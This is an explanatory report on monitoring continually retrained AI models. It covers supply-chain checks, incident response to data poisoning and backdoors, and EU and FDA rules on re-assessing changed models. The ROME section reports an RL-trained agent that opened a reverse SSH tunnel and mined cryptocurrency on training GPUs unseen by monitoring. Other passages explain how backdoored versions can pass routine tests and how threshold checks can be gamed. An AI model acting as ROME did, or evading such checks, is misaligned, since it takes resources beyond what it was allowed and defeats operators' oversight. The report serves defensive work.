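The shop checks a base model's signature when it downloads the model. That signature will still verify a month later, even if the publisher has since withdrawn the model because of a backdoor. A check at purchase covers one component on one day, but afterwards code packages get new versions, hosts change their software and customers send new feedback.

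Continuous monitoring therefore requires the shop to repeat the purchase check and to keep a current list of everything it runs, an approved reference for each item, and older versions to return to. The shop also needs a way to hear about changes and somebody with the authority to stop a release at short notice.

### What governments recommend

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, covers drift and poisoned data together. It recommends that operators validate the system each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and clean the data before every training run. It also recommends keeping the data in a signed, append-only database, which stores each change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. If the database fails its certificate check when a training run opens it,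 the report advises operators to abort the run and audit the entire database.

Covering drift and poisoning together makes sense because both can first appear as a change in the same measurements. The speed of a change can help the shop decide how quickly to respond, but it is weak evidence of the cause. The NSA suggests that slow changes more likely come from drift and abrupt ones from an attack. However, when the shop cuts its refund window, the right answer changes overnight with no attacker involved, and a fraudster who adds 20 conversations a week causes no abrupt change.

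The NSA also advises adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, but experiments that Souly and colleagues published later in 2025 suggest that extra clean text gives little protection.

For the rest of the supply chain, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries advise organisations to keep bills of materials, a registry of tested and approved model versions, and an incident response plan that covers the AI supply chain. They also recommend testing models periodically, especially those that keep learning, and protecting the reference data for those tests, because poisoned reference data makes the comparison worthless. The shop's frozen test cases, human-scored anchors and drift baseline therefore need the same access controls as the weights.

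Neither document specifies how often to check or how large a change should stop a release. The NSA lets the interval vary by system, and the Australian guidance tells organisations to set priorities through their own risk assessments. Some of this vagueness is reasonable because a hospital and a shop face different harms, but an operator could claim to follow both documents while checking its system prompt once a year.

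Specialists haven't settled these questions either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants asked who should monitor, who should fix the problems, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also found it unclear what the plan is when somebody detects an anomaly. The report collects such questions without trying to answer them, so an operator can't use it as a checklist.

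### A schedule for the shop

There are no official intervals to copy, so the shop has to consider how fast each component can change and how much harm a bad change could do before the next check. If bad changes happen at random times, they last on average for half the interval between checks. With a daily check, a bad system prompt would stay in use for an average of 12 hours and affect about 71,000 requests, compared with about 50 requests if the shop checked every minute.

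The intervals in this table are suggestions based on that reasoning. Several of the checks come from *Development-time threats*, a guide from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The guide recommends comparing the weights' checksum with an approved one at each update, and keeping system prompts, reward functions and feedback data under version control.

| Component | Event to watch for | How often | Action |
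|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | A changed hash, or a source with a new owner | At every download and before every training run | Stop the training and audit the data |
| Feedback stream | Many ratings from new or linked accounts, or about one product | Daily, and before each weekly snapshot | Quarantine those conversations |
| Base model | A warning from the developer, or a changed hash | Warnings daily, hash at every load | Hold releases and trace the versions built on it |
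| Adapters | A new file, or a changed hash | At every load | Refuse to load it until somebody has tested it with the base model |
| Code packages | A report of a malicious or vulnerable version | Automatic alerts, at least daily | Block the version, rebuild, and replace any credentials it could read |
| Build system | A build from an unapproved branch, or a package from a failed build | At every build | Reject the output and suspend publishing |
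| Training run | Connections to unknown servers, unexplained processor use, new kinds of tool call | Continuously | Cut the network connection, pause the run and save its records |
| System prompt | A hash that isn't on the approved list | Every minute, and whenever a server starts | Restore the approved prompt |
| Serving software | A change in version, routing or numerical precision | At every change, with live test requests hourly | Reverse the change |
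| Host | A shift in the replies to fixed probes, or a security notice | Probes hourly, notices daily | Rerun the reference tests and question the host |

The dataset check matters even for a dataset the shop has used before. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users download. According to the NSA, buying enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. If the dataset's publisher recorded a hash for each file, the shop can discard every file that no longer matches its hash.

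### When a new version arrives every five hours

In a weekly cycle, an employee can spend a day or two examining each candidate version. A five-hour loop like Cursor's produces 33 versions a week, only about eight of which would finish during a 40-hour working week. An employee who did nothing else would have little more than an hour for each version. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of scaling human review alongside rapid rollouts as a barrier to monitoring. Following the NSA's advice to validate the system whenever user feedback enters it would also require 33 validations a week.

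In such a loop, most release decisions have to be automated, and people have to supervise the automatic checks. An engineer can set the limits in advance, examine one version a day in depth, and look at every version that a check stops.

The checks should compare each candidate with both its predecessor and a fixed version from the previous week. Suppose the shop adopted a five-hour loop and accepted any version whose refund approval rate was within 0.3 percentage points of its predecessor's. If each version raised the rate by 0.2 points, all 33 versions in a week would pass, and the rate would rise by 6.6 points. A limit of one point from the fixed version would reject the sixth version.

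A fast loop also increases the storage needed to keep old versions. Thirty-three full copies of a one-terabyte model like Composer 2 take up 33 terabytes. If the difference between consecutive checkpoints is a twentieth of the model's size, one full copy and 32 differences take up 2.6 terabytes. But to restore a version, engineers need the full copy and every difference up to that version, so they should record each version's hash and check it after rebuilding.

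### The changes to Grok's system prompt

Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI served users of the social network X a version of its chatbot Grok with a faulty system prompt. The company blamed employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok briefly censored some sources in February. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison quotes the explanation from xAI's Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had changed the prompt, thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation.

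At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, this time to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that its automated systems miss. It didn't say who had made the change or how they got past the review. Some of Grok's output attributed the change to "some rogue employee", but that output isn't evidence of what happened inside xAI.

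A review that one person can bypass protects only against mistakes by people who follow the rules. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy each prompt, and that software compare the prompt in use with the approved versions. At the shop, a check every minute would catch an unapproved edit within about a minute, provided whoever made it couldn't also change the list of approved versions.

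A check of the prompt file alone might have missed the July incident, which began when xAI updated code that feeds into Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update brought back old instructions, and Grok then produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Engineers found the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and testing the results. One was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of a user's post, which led Grok to echo extremist posts.

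xAI had said in May that it was publishing its prompts, yet Willison points out that a sentence it blamed for the July incident doesn't appear in the published history. Willison recommends updating that history automatically whenever xAI deploys a prompt. The shop should likewise hash the standing instructions after its software has assembled them, just before it adds the customer's message. A reviewer could still approve an update like the one in July without noticing the old instructions, so any new hash should also trigger a short set of behaviour tests.

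Restoring the prompt isn't enough in a system that learns from its users. If a bad prompt ran at the shop for 16 hours, it would affect about 95,000 requests and about 19,000 of the week's 200,000 rated conversations. Unless the shop removed those conversations, almost 10% of the next training set would be replies written under the bad prompt.

### ROME and the firewall alerts

Researchers linked to Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent that carries out programming and other tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall gave the first sign of trouble when it detected a burst of security violations from the training servers. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* quotes the researchers' description of traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal network resources. The article says that nobody saw this behaviour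 in the training stage, which is misleading because ROME was in training at the time. Lai and colleagues say more precisely that the monitoring of the training did not detect it.

The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured firewall or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern. The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred when the agent was calling tools and running code.

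In one case, ROME had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, which lets an outside computer reach into a network through a connection started from inside. Firewall rules for incoming traffic don't stop such connections. In another case, it had diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining.

The more often the agent uses tools, the less a match in timing proves. If it uses them 20% of the time, ten unrelated alerts have about a one in ten million chance of all coinciding with tool use, but at 90% the chance is 35%. The commands themselves are better evidence, so the shop should record every command its assistant runs in training, with the time and run number.

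The researchers had other sources of evidence. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on ROME, says their software could report the computing resources used by each sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent practises. The agent's software could also intercept destructive commands, though a command that opens a tunnel may not count as destructive. A proxy also handled every request from the agent's sandbox to the model, and each request included the history of the task. If engineers label those requests and the firewall alerts with the same run number, they can match them in minutes.

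Allowing outgoing connections only to a short list of servers during training would be safer still. It would have stopped the tunnel and probably the mining, and the firewall would still have logged the attempts.

### The response, in order

Lai and colleagues describe ROME's behaviour as spontaneous, with no attacker involved, but nobody could have known that from the first alerts. The early steps of a response should therefore be the same for an accident and an attack.

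Suppose the shop discovers, after four weekly cycles, that a fraudster fed it 250 poisoned conversations about kettles in the first week:

| Week | Version in use | Conversations collected | Version trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 0 | Include the fraudster's 250 | Version 1 |
| 2 | Version 1 | Include version 1's replies | Version 2 |
| 3 | Version 2 | Include version 2's replies | Version 3 |
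| 4 | Version 3 | Include version 3's replies | Version 4 |

Versions 1 to 4 are all suspect, and so are the 600,000 conversations from weeks 2 to 4. The problem can pass from one version to the next through the replies in the training data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, but not through the weights, because the shop starts each retraining from the same base model.

#### Hold releases

The shop first stops all releases and retraining. Otherwise its automatic pipeline, which runs in a five-hour loop, could replace a restored version with another suspect one the same day. The shop also saves copies of the suspect versions and suspends the automatic deletion of logs, because investigators will need both. If an attack may have stolen credentials, as the Miasma worm did, the shop also replaces them at this point.

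#### Return to a trusted version

Next, the shop restores version 0, along with the tokenizer, system prompt and serving software it tested with that version. Version 0 predates the known poisoned conversations, but the fraudster may have started earlier, so the shop should still send it some refund requests about kettles.

A version that is four weeks old may be almost as accurate as a new one, since monthly retraining worked nearly as well as weekly retraining at the children's hospital in Perth. But if the shop cut its refund window during those four weeks, version 0 will tell customers the old window. The shop can add the new policy to the prompt, or have employees handle refunds until the rebuilt version is ready. If the base model is suspect, no earlier version built on it is safe to restore, and the shop needs a different model or more employees.

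The shop should practise this switch before needing it. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o, and the shop would receive about 143,000 requests in that time.

#### Trace what descends from the suspect part

The shop then searches its provenance records for everything that the poisoned conversations could have affected:

1. Put the poisoned conversations on a list.
2. Find every record that gives something on the list as an input, and add the output of that step to the list.
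3. Repeat until the list stops growing.

The records must include which version wrote each reply, or the search will stop at version 1. The list may also contain things other than models, such as test cases from recent conversations, a drift baseline updated in week 3, or a judge trained on the assistant's replies. If the shop used these to approve the rebuilt version, it would be comparing it with contaminated references.

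A five-hour loop would produce about 134 versions in four weeks. Engineers can find the first version that visibly misbehaves by testing the middle one, then the middle of the half that must contain the change, and so on. This takes at most eight rounds of tests if the fault persists once it has appeared. But the poisoning may have started earlier, because a backdoor can be too weak to notice at first, as in the Qwen experiment by Lai and colleagues. The shop should therefore return to a version from before the suspect data arrived, not just from before the first bad refund.

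#### Rebuild

The shop trains the new version from the base model, using older trusted data and the week 1 conversations, excluding those from the fraudster's accounts. It loses three weeks of feedback by setting aside the other 600,000 conversations. Screening them instead would be risky, because a model can pass on a trait through replies that look harmless. The shop could still use the opening messages from genuine customers and have version 0 write new replies to them.

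If the training platform or build system might be compromised, the rebuild should run on freshly installed machines. Fine-tuning version 4 on clean data would be quicker, but this method left some backdoors almost intact in experiments.

#### Retest

The rebuilt version won't have the same hash as any earlier one, so the shop has to judge it by its behaviour. The shop runs the usual paired comparison with version 0, then sends the same kettle requests to version 0, version 4 and the rebuilt version. If only version 4 approves improper refunds, the shop has probably found the cause and removed it. If version 4 behaves normally too, the shop may have blamed the wrong data, or its tests may lack the real trigger.

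If the rebuilt version approves none of 300 improper refund requests that contain the trigger, the shop can be 95% confident that the true approval rate for such requests is below 1%. The shop can then begin a staged release, and it should keep the kettle requests in its permanent test set.

### Cost and alarm fatigue

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If the shop ran ten statistical checks every hour, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would get about 17 false alarms a week. Investigating them at half an hour each would take more than a working day. Employees who keep finding nothing start to dismiss alarms, and the case of ROME's developers shows how easily people can explain away a real one.

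Hash checks almost never raise an alarm by chance. A mismatch means something changed, although often an engineer has forgotten to record an approved change. The shop can therefore block a release automatically, at any hour, when a hash check fails. A statistical alarm at night can usually wait until morning, unless a second, independent check also raises an alarm or large refunds are involved.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees (168 hours a week / 40 hours each = 4.2), before allowing for holidays and illness. xAI can afford that, but a small shop is better off with an automatic fallback, such as holding large refunds overnight. Hourly probes of a rented model cost very little, so most of the budget will go on people and long tests of agents. Participants in the NIST workshops said some companies may avoid monitoring because of its cost,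 and developers have little incentive to build it unless customers will pay for it.

### Privacy and suppliers who won't share records

To trace an incident, the shop has to link each conversation to an account, a time and a model version. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of activity can help identify a user even without a name. The shop can limit this risk by deleting conversation text sooner than the hashes and version numbers, and by restricting who can link these records to an account. But if it deletes the text after two weeks and discovers the poisoning after four weeks, it can't read the poisoned conversations. It should allow for a realistic delay in discovery when it sets the deletion date.

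Suppliers have reasons to keep their records private. Workshop participants told NIST that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a supplier can't legally share without consent.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that customers use contracts to set security requirements, obtain audit rights and ensure continuity of service. It also says they should make sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them. The NSA suggests asking for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". The word "known" lets a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data honestly sign the certificate, so the shop should also ask what the supplier checked, how and when.

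If a supplier refuses to share its records, the shop can still keep a fixed copy of each release, test every new one and limit what the assistant can do, but it can't trace a problem inside the supplier's model. If the supplier then announces that some of its training data was poisoned, the shop would have to treat every release from that supplier as suspect, along with every version of the assistant built on one, whereas lineage records might show that only one release was affected.

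## When the law requires a changed model to be assessed again

The security agencies' advice on monitoring is voluntary, so the shop decides how thoroughly to test each update. But the law requires some AI systems to be assessed before anyone may use them, and the assessment describes the system as it was on that day. Requiring a new assessment after every change would mean 52 a year for a model retrained weekly, and about 1,750 for one retrained every five hours, like Cursor's. Without any such requirement, a company could have a harmless version assessed and then replace it with a harmful one. The law therefore has to define how much a system must change to count as a new one.

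### The European Union's test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Answering questions about orders and refunds isn't on the list, so the shop's assistant can change without a new assessment under these rules. If the shop also used its model to rank job applicants, that would be a high-risk use.

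The shop then has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For a hiring tool, the company that provides the system does this itself, without an outside examiner. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the company only uses the system in-house. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if both of these are true:

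1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as the Act's examples of changes that may affect compliance. These examples don't help much with a model that changes every week.

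*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose series had support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others. It describes a closer case, in which a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. That is probably a substantial modification. CERRE leaves open whether three smaller changes would also count: retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, lowering the score needed for the shortlist, and a supplier's switch to a newer base model. Each could shift results between demographic groups.

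Older EU guidance on product safety gives a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Under the same guidance, a company needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect, which lowers the cost of a new assessment.

More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations will come later.

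### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) also exempts changes to systems that "continue to learn", if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Recital 128 describes such systems as adapting automatically. The shop's engineers retrain the model themselves each week, so it's unclear whether this exemption covers their changes. They can probably rely on the definition of a substantial modification instead, since it excludes any planned change.

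The shop should therefore describe weekly retraining in its first assessment, including where the data comes from, which tests each version must pass and how much results may change. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A provider that assesses its own hiring tool has an incentive to define it broadly, and no outsider has to approve the plan beforehand.

Small planned changes can also add up, as when the refund approval rate rose by 0.2 points with each version. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. It also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed two others. A planned update to the first can make the others less reliable, even though nobody has changed them.

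CERRE says an A/B test of an updated version could count either as research or as deployment of the modified system. The shop would need to settle which it is before it let a new version rank even 1% of applicants. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can run real-world tests under Article 60, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

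### Monitoring, feedback loops and poisoning

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life. Article 12 requires these systems to log events that help identify a substantial modification, and Article 19 generally requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring tool can easily create this kind of feedback loop. If managers interview only the people it shortlists, the next training set contains no evidence about how well the others would have done.

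The same article requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. This duty matters because the test for substantial modification is a poor safeguard against backdoors. A poisoned weekly version can be trained on the planned kind of data and pass every planned accuracy test, so it looks like a routine update. The shop's plan should therefore also require comparing each new version with the previous one.

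### When the rules apply

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
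| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A provider that waits for the template could have only three months to use it.

Other systems already in use when the rules begin are exempt unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The law firm Cobalt's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says the amending law doesn't explain which changes count as significant. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system may have had no initial assessment in which its provider could have planned changes, so the provider may be unable to rely on advance planning, even for routine retraining.

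This gives companies a reason to put a system into service before December 2027 and then leave it unchanged. They would avoid a legal assessment, but the system could still drift, as the hospital admission model in Perth did.

The amendments also help companies that build on someone else's system. If the shop turns a system it bought into a high-risk one, the shop becomes the legal provider. The original provider must then share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give the shop access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

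### Updates to general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many products. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that significantly modifies such a model becomes its provider. The indicative threshold for a significant change is a third of the computing used to train the original. If the shop's 200,000 weekly conversations average 500 tokens and the base model was trained on 15 trillion, one pass through the weekly data takes about 1/150,000 of the original computing, far below the threshold.

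Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories to its transparency chapter agree to keep their model documentation up to date and to retain earlier versions for ten years after the model's release.

The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Their developers give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or access to new tools, has materially undermined that explanation. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update and the supporting risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Developers also update the reports for their most capable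 models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The developer still judges whether a change is material. A developer that expects a change to be subtle, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, might see no reason to revise its report.

### The American approach to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device again if its maker wants to change it in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes to the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

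Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should have three parts: a description of the specific changes, a protocol for how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, individually and together. As a hypothetical example, a plan for software that warns of sepsis might allow retraining every three months on the same type of hospital record. Each new version would have to catch at least 85% of cases overall and 80% in every age group, and the maker would discard any version that failed.

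An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted its maker's use of such a plan. Plans remain uncommon. When the agency finalised its guidance in December 2024, it had authorised roughly 1,000 AI-enabled devices, and most had no plan.

The American system is stricter in that the FDA reviews the plan before the maker can use it. It covers both automatic changes and those engineers make by hand, which avoids the EU's uncertainty about what "continue to learn" means. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the AI Act's requirements fit with EU device law when a device keeps learning.

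Approving changes in advance works only if someone notices when an approved device goes wrong. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, examined adverse-event reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the FDA's reporting system is insufficient for judging their safety and effectiveness. The system suits visible failures, such as a broken part, but a doctor who receives a slightly worse prediction may never know there is anything to report. These findings concern AI devices in general, so they don't show whether devices with change plans do better or worse.

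### A proposal for three kinds of trigger

Words such as "material" and "substantial" leave providers a lot of discretion. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall, who also compiled the scorecard of providers' disclosures, proposed replacing them with three triggers. Here, "trigger" means an event that creates a duty to act, not the input that activates a backdoor.

- A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark results or refusals shift beyond a threshold, or when it gains a dangerous ability it didn't have before. The provider must evaluate the model fully again.
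- A drift trigger applies when replies to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a safety classifier, the routing or the tokenizer. The provider must record the change in a disclosure log within a fixed period.

The proposal is for companies that offer models through an API, but it can also be applied to the shop's assistant:

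| Change | Capability trigger | Drift trigger | Component trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining | Only after a large shift in test results | Sometimes | No, if only the weights change |
| New base model | Likely | Almost certain | Yes, if it brings a new tokenizer |
| Edited system prompt | Possible | Possible | Always |

The new base model rightly gets the most scrutiny. The system prompt also gets more scrutiny than it would under rules that focus on weights, and the Grok incidents show why it should. A harmless correction to the prompt would only need a log entry, while an edit that changed what the assistant refuses to do could require a full evaluation.

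When a model is retrained weekly, a new version that stays below both thresholds requires no disclosure, because the list of components doesn't include the weights. A version with a well-hidden backdoor would probably stay below them. Logging each new set of weights by its hash would close this gap in the record with almost no effort, though it wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

### Objections to the triggers

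Abraham and Bucknall don't say where the thresholds should lie, and setting them is difficult. Suppose the assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a regulator tests it on 500 prompts before and after each update. The regulator draws new prompts each time so that the shop can't tune the model to them. Chance alone would move the measured refusal rate by one percentage point or more about half the time. A five-point threshold would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would miss a real fall from 95% to 92% about nine times in ten. Larger tests would help, but every update would cost more to test.

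Reusing the same prompts would reduce the noise but make the test easier to game. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones, but accept that neither would eliminate the problem. They also expect providers to resist fixed thresholds because these bring more audits and leave less freedom to make quick changes.

Disclosure could also help attackers. If the shop announced that it had replaced its fraud classifier on Tuesday, fraudsters would know when to look for new weaknesses. This is a good reason to withhold some details from the public, but not to hide the change. The shop could publish the date and the new version's name, and give the technical details only to a regulator. Attackers can detect many changes by testing the service, so hiding them mostly hurts honest customers who don't run such tests.

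A more practical worry is that nobody will read the reports. A shop that edited its prompt three times a week would add 156 entries to its log every year, and a regulator overseeing 1,000 companies like it would receive 156,000. Most would describe trivial changes. A searchable log is still useful when nobody reads it regularly, because an investigator can look up what changed just before a problem began. Regulators should require direct notification only for capability triggers, which ought to be rare enough for someone to read every notification.
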